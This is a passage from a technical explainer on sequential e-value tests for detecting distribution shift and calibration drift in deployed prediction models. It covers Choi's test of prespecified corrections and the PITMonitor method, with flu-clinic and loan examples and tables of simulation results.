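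This bet depends on the delay model. Suppose a new reporting system reveals all defaults in the first month, while the default rate stays at 10%. The log wealth then rises by an average of 0.038 nats per loan in that month, and about 80 loans are enough to cause a false alarm.

### Confirming a correction proposed in advance

Late labels are too slow to guide a search for an unknown shift, but they can test a specific hypothesis. A clinic might see its flag rate rise in January, infer from the predictions that flu has doubled, and check this against the diagnoses that arrive in February. The clinic can fix all its bets in January, so it doesn't need early labels to learn how to bet.

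Choi designed a test for this situation. Let p(y | x) be the original model's prediction and let w(y) be the proposed change in the frequency of label y. The corrected prediction is

$$p_w(y\mid x) = \frac{w(y)\,p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'} w(y')\,p(y'\mid x)}, \qquad\text{and the factor is}\qquad e = \frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)} .$$

This factor is a likelihood ratio, so it has expectation 1 for every input if the original predictions are right. The clinic can choose w from separate pilot data, but not from the outcomes it will use for the test.

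In the flu example, prevalence rises from 20% to 40%, so w is 2 for flu and 0.75 for no flu. The table shows the resulting bets.

| Patient | Original probability of flu | Corrected probability | Factor if the patient has flu | Factor if not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 67% | 84% | 1.26 | 0.47 |
| Not flagged | 5% | 13% | 2.45 | 0.92 |

The accumulated log wealth equals the corrected model's total lead over the original in log score, a familiar measure of accuracy. A prediction's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For a flagged patient with flu, the corrected prediction scores log 0.84 and the original scores log 0.67. The difference is 0.23, which is the logarithm of 1.26. The alarm comes when the total lead exceeds 3.0 nats, so anyone who already tracks both models' log scores can run the test by comparing their totals.

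If the correction is right, the log wealth grows by about 0.056 nats per diagnosis and reaches the threshold after about 53 diagnoses. A bet on the flu rate alone needs only about 29, because it also gains when more patients with flu-like symptoms arrive. Choi's test ignores the mix of patients, so a health campaign that brings in more coughing patients can't cause a false alarm as long as the risk for a given patient stays the same.

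### False alarms, miscalibration and small batches

Choi tested the method on simulated data with a Gaussian process, a regression model that predicts a mean and a variance for each outcome. When the outcomes followed the model's predictions, the method raised a false alarm within 200 observations in 3.25% of 2,000 runs. When the outcomes shifted by one standard deviation, the method detected the shift with 50 observations in 96.3% of runs. A likelihood-ratio test designed for exactly 50 observations detected it in 99.3%.

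The guarantee depends heavily on the original model's calibration. Choi generated outcomes with a larger variance than the model predicted, but without the proposed shift. The false-alarm rate rose to 36.45% when the true variance was twice the predicted variance, and to 90.65% when it was four times as large. An overconfident model can therefore trigger an alarm even if nothing has changed since the developers built it. Checking calibration on reference data beforehand would reveal this problem.

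Another experiment compared a correction known in advance with one estimated from a small batch of labels. With ten labels, the average log loss (the negative of the log score) was 1.79 without a correction, 1.65 with the estimated correction and 1.59 with the known one. The known correction had an advantage because it was exactly right in this experiment. With larger batches, the estimated correction became competitive.

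A wrong guess about the size of the shift reduces the test's power but can't cause extra false alarms when the original predictions are right. An alarm doesn't prove that the proposed size is correct, since a smaller or larger correction in the same direction might also have triggered it, so the size of the shift has to be measured separately.

### Two boundaries and the wrong explanation

*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) extends the test to corrections h(x, y) that depend on both the input and the outcome. A clinic could propose that flu has become more likely only among children, or that a new instrument adds a constant to every measurement. The factor is again the corrected prediction divided by the original one.

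The extension also adds a lower boundary. If the corrected predictions are right, the inverse of the wealth is a test martingale, so the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.05. The monitor therefore applies Wald's sequential test to the predictions, rejecting the original ones if the wealth rises above 20 and the corrected ones if it falls below 0.05. Between these boundaries, the result is inconclusive.

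Late labels can help separate the three explanations of a 38% flag rate, which no analysis of the inputs could do. The table shows how the flu correction performs under each explanation.

| What really happened | Average change in log wealth per diagnosis | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label shift: flu doubled | +0.056 | Passes 20 after about 53 diagnoses |
| Covariate shift: more coughing patients | −0.056 | Falls below 0.05 after about 54 |
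| Second virus: more false positives | −0.140 | Falls below 0.05 after about 21 |

The lower boundary rejects the correction in the last two cases, but the original predictions are right only under covariate shift. With the second virus, 42% of flagged patients have flu, so the original prediction of 67% is also too high, though closer than the corrected 84%.

The test can also reach the upper boundary when the proposed correction is wrong. In one of Choi's simulations, the proposed correction was an 80% increase in the variance of the outcomes, but only their mean had changed. The test still confirmed the correction within 200 observations in 62% of runs, and in 97% when the mean shift was a third larger. A shift in the mean makes the squared errors larger, and large squared errors count as evidence for the variance correction.

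A wrong correction can be confirmed even if its wealth tends to fall. When only the variance had risen, log-wealth for a correction to the mean fell by an average of 0.174 nats per observation, but 14% of runs still passed the upper boundary at some point. The 5% limit didn't apply because the original predictions were wrong too.

If small shifts don't matter, the monitor can test a shift that would require action against the largest tolerable shift, rather than against no shift. For a suitable family of shifts, the false-alarm bound then holds for every shift up to the tolerance. Choi tried this with a tolerance of 0.25 and an action level of 0.55. The alarm rate was 3.9% for a true shift of 0.25, 27% for 0.35 and 83% for 0.45. The wealth tends to grow only when the true shift is above 0.40, the midpoint of the two levels, so the test can be slow to detect shifts just beyond the tolerance.

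### PITMonitor: testing whether calibration has changed

An operator can use outcomes to test for any change in calibration without having a particular correction in mind. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor for models that predict a whole distribution. PIT stands for probability integral transform, the predicted probability of a value at or below the actual outcome. If a house sells for $500,000 and the model gave a 90% chance of a price at or below that, the PIT is 0.9.

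For a perfectly calibrated model, PITs are uniform between 0 and 1. If the model becomes overconfident, they cluster near 0 and 1, even if its average prediction is still correct. PITMonitor's null hypothesis is that the PITs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which needn't be uniform. A model that has always been overconfident therefore causes no extra false alarms, unlike in Choi's test. But an improvement in calibration can also trigger an alarm, because it changes the PITs' distribution.

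The monitor turns each PIT into a conformal p-value by ranking it among all the PITs so far. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into B bins and bets that p-values will keep falling where they have fallen before:

$$e_t = B \times \frac{\text{count in the bin that contains } p_t}{\text{total count in all bins}} .$$

Every bin starts with a count of 1, and the monitor adds the new p-value only after computing its factor. To allow for an unknown start of the shift, the monitor spreads one unit of wealth over all possible start times:

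$$M_t = e_t\,(M_{t-1} + w_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}, \qquad M_0 = 0 .$$

This is the update rule of an e-detector, except that the weights sum to 1, as in Liu and colleagues' restarting portfolio. This bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm. PITMonitor's weights shrink faster than the portfolio's shares, so for a shift after 2,500 observations, its restart penalty is 15.6 nats, compared with 12.3 for the portfolio.

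Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, a synthetic regression benchmark, using 100 bins and α = 5%. Each of 10,000 streams had 2,500 observations before the drift began and 2,500 after. The table shows how often each method raised its first alarm after the drift began, and the average delay, measured in observations. ADWIN, HDDM_A and DDM are established drift detectors.

| Method | False alarms before the drift | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Local, expanding drift |
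| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, delay 77 | 96.2%, delay 189 | 96.2%, delay 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, delay 27 | 99.1%, delay 27 | 99.1%, delay 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, delay 60 | 94.0%, delay 168 | 52.5%, delay 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, delay 405 | 90.0%, delay 666 | 22.0%, delay 2,050 |

PITMonitor and ADWIN each detected the drift in every stream where it hadn't already raised a false alarm. ADWIN was faster in all three scenarios and had fewer false alarms, but its guarantee covers only a single comparison window, so its false-alarm rate could rise on longer streams. The other four detectors that Farran tested, all with default settings, raised false alarms in over 90% of streams.

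The local drift starts in only part of the input space and expands in stages, so few PITs change early on. PITMonitor is also subject to contamination, like an ordinary conformal test martingale, and its bin counts still mostly reflect the 2,500 p-values from before the drift. Farran suggests fewer bins or periodic resets of the counts for shifts that follow a long stable period.

Real data may also violate the null before anything goes wrong with the model, whereas FriedmanDrift is stable until the drift begins. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set the thresholds of other detectors for a 5% false alarm rate on shuffled data. On real streams in their original order, 68% to 99% of runs with no simulated fault raised an alarm, mainly because the data were drifting. Raising the thresholds to prevent these alarms left the detectors with almost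 no power to detect the fault.

Delays that depend on the outcome also violate PITMonitor's null. In the loan book, a monitor that processed outcomes as they arrived would receive only defaults for a year. It would then probably register the first repayments as a change in calibration.
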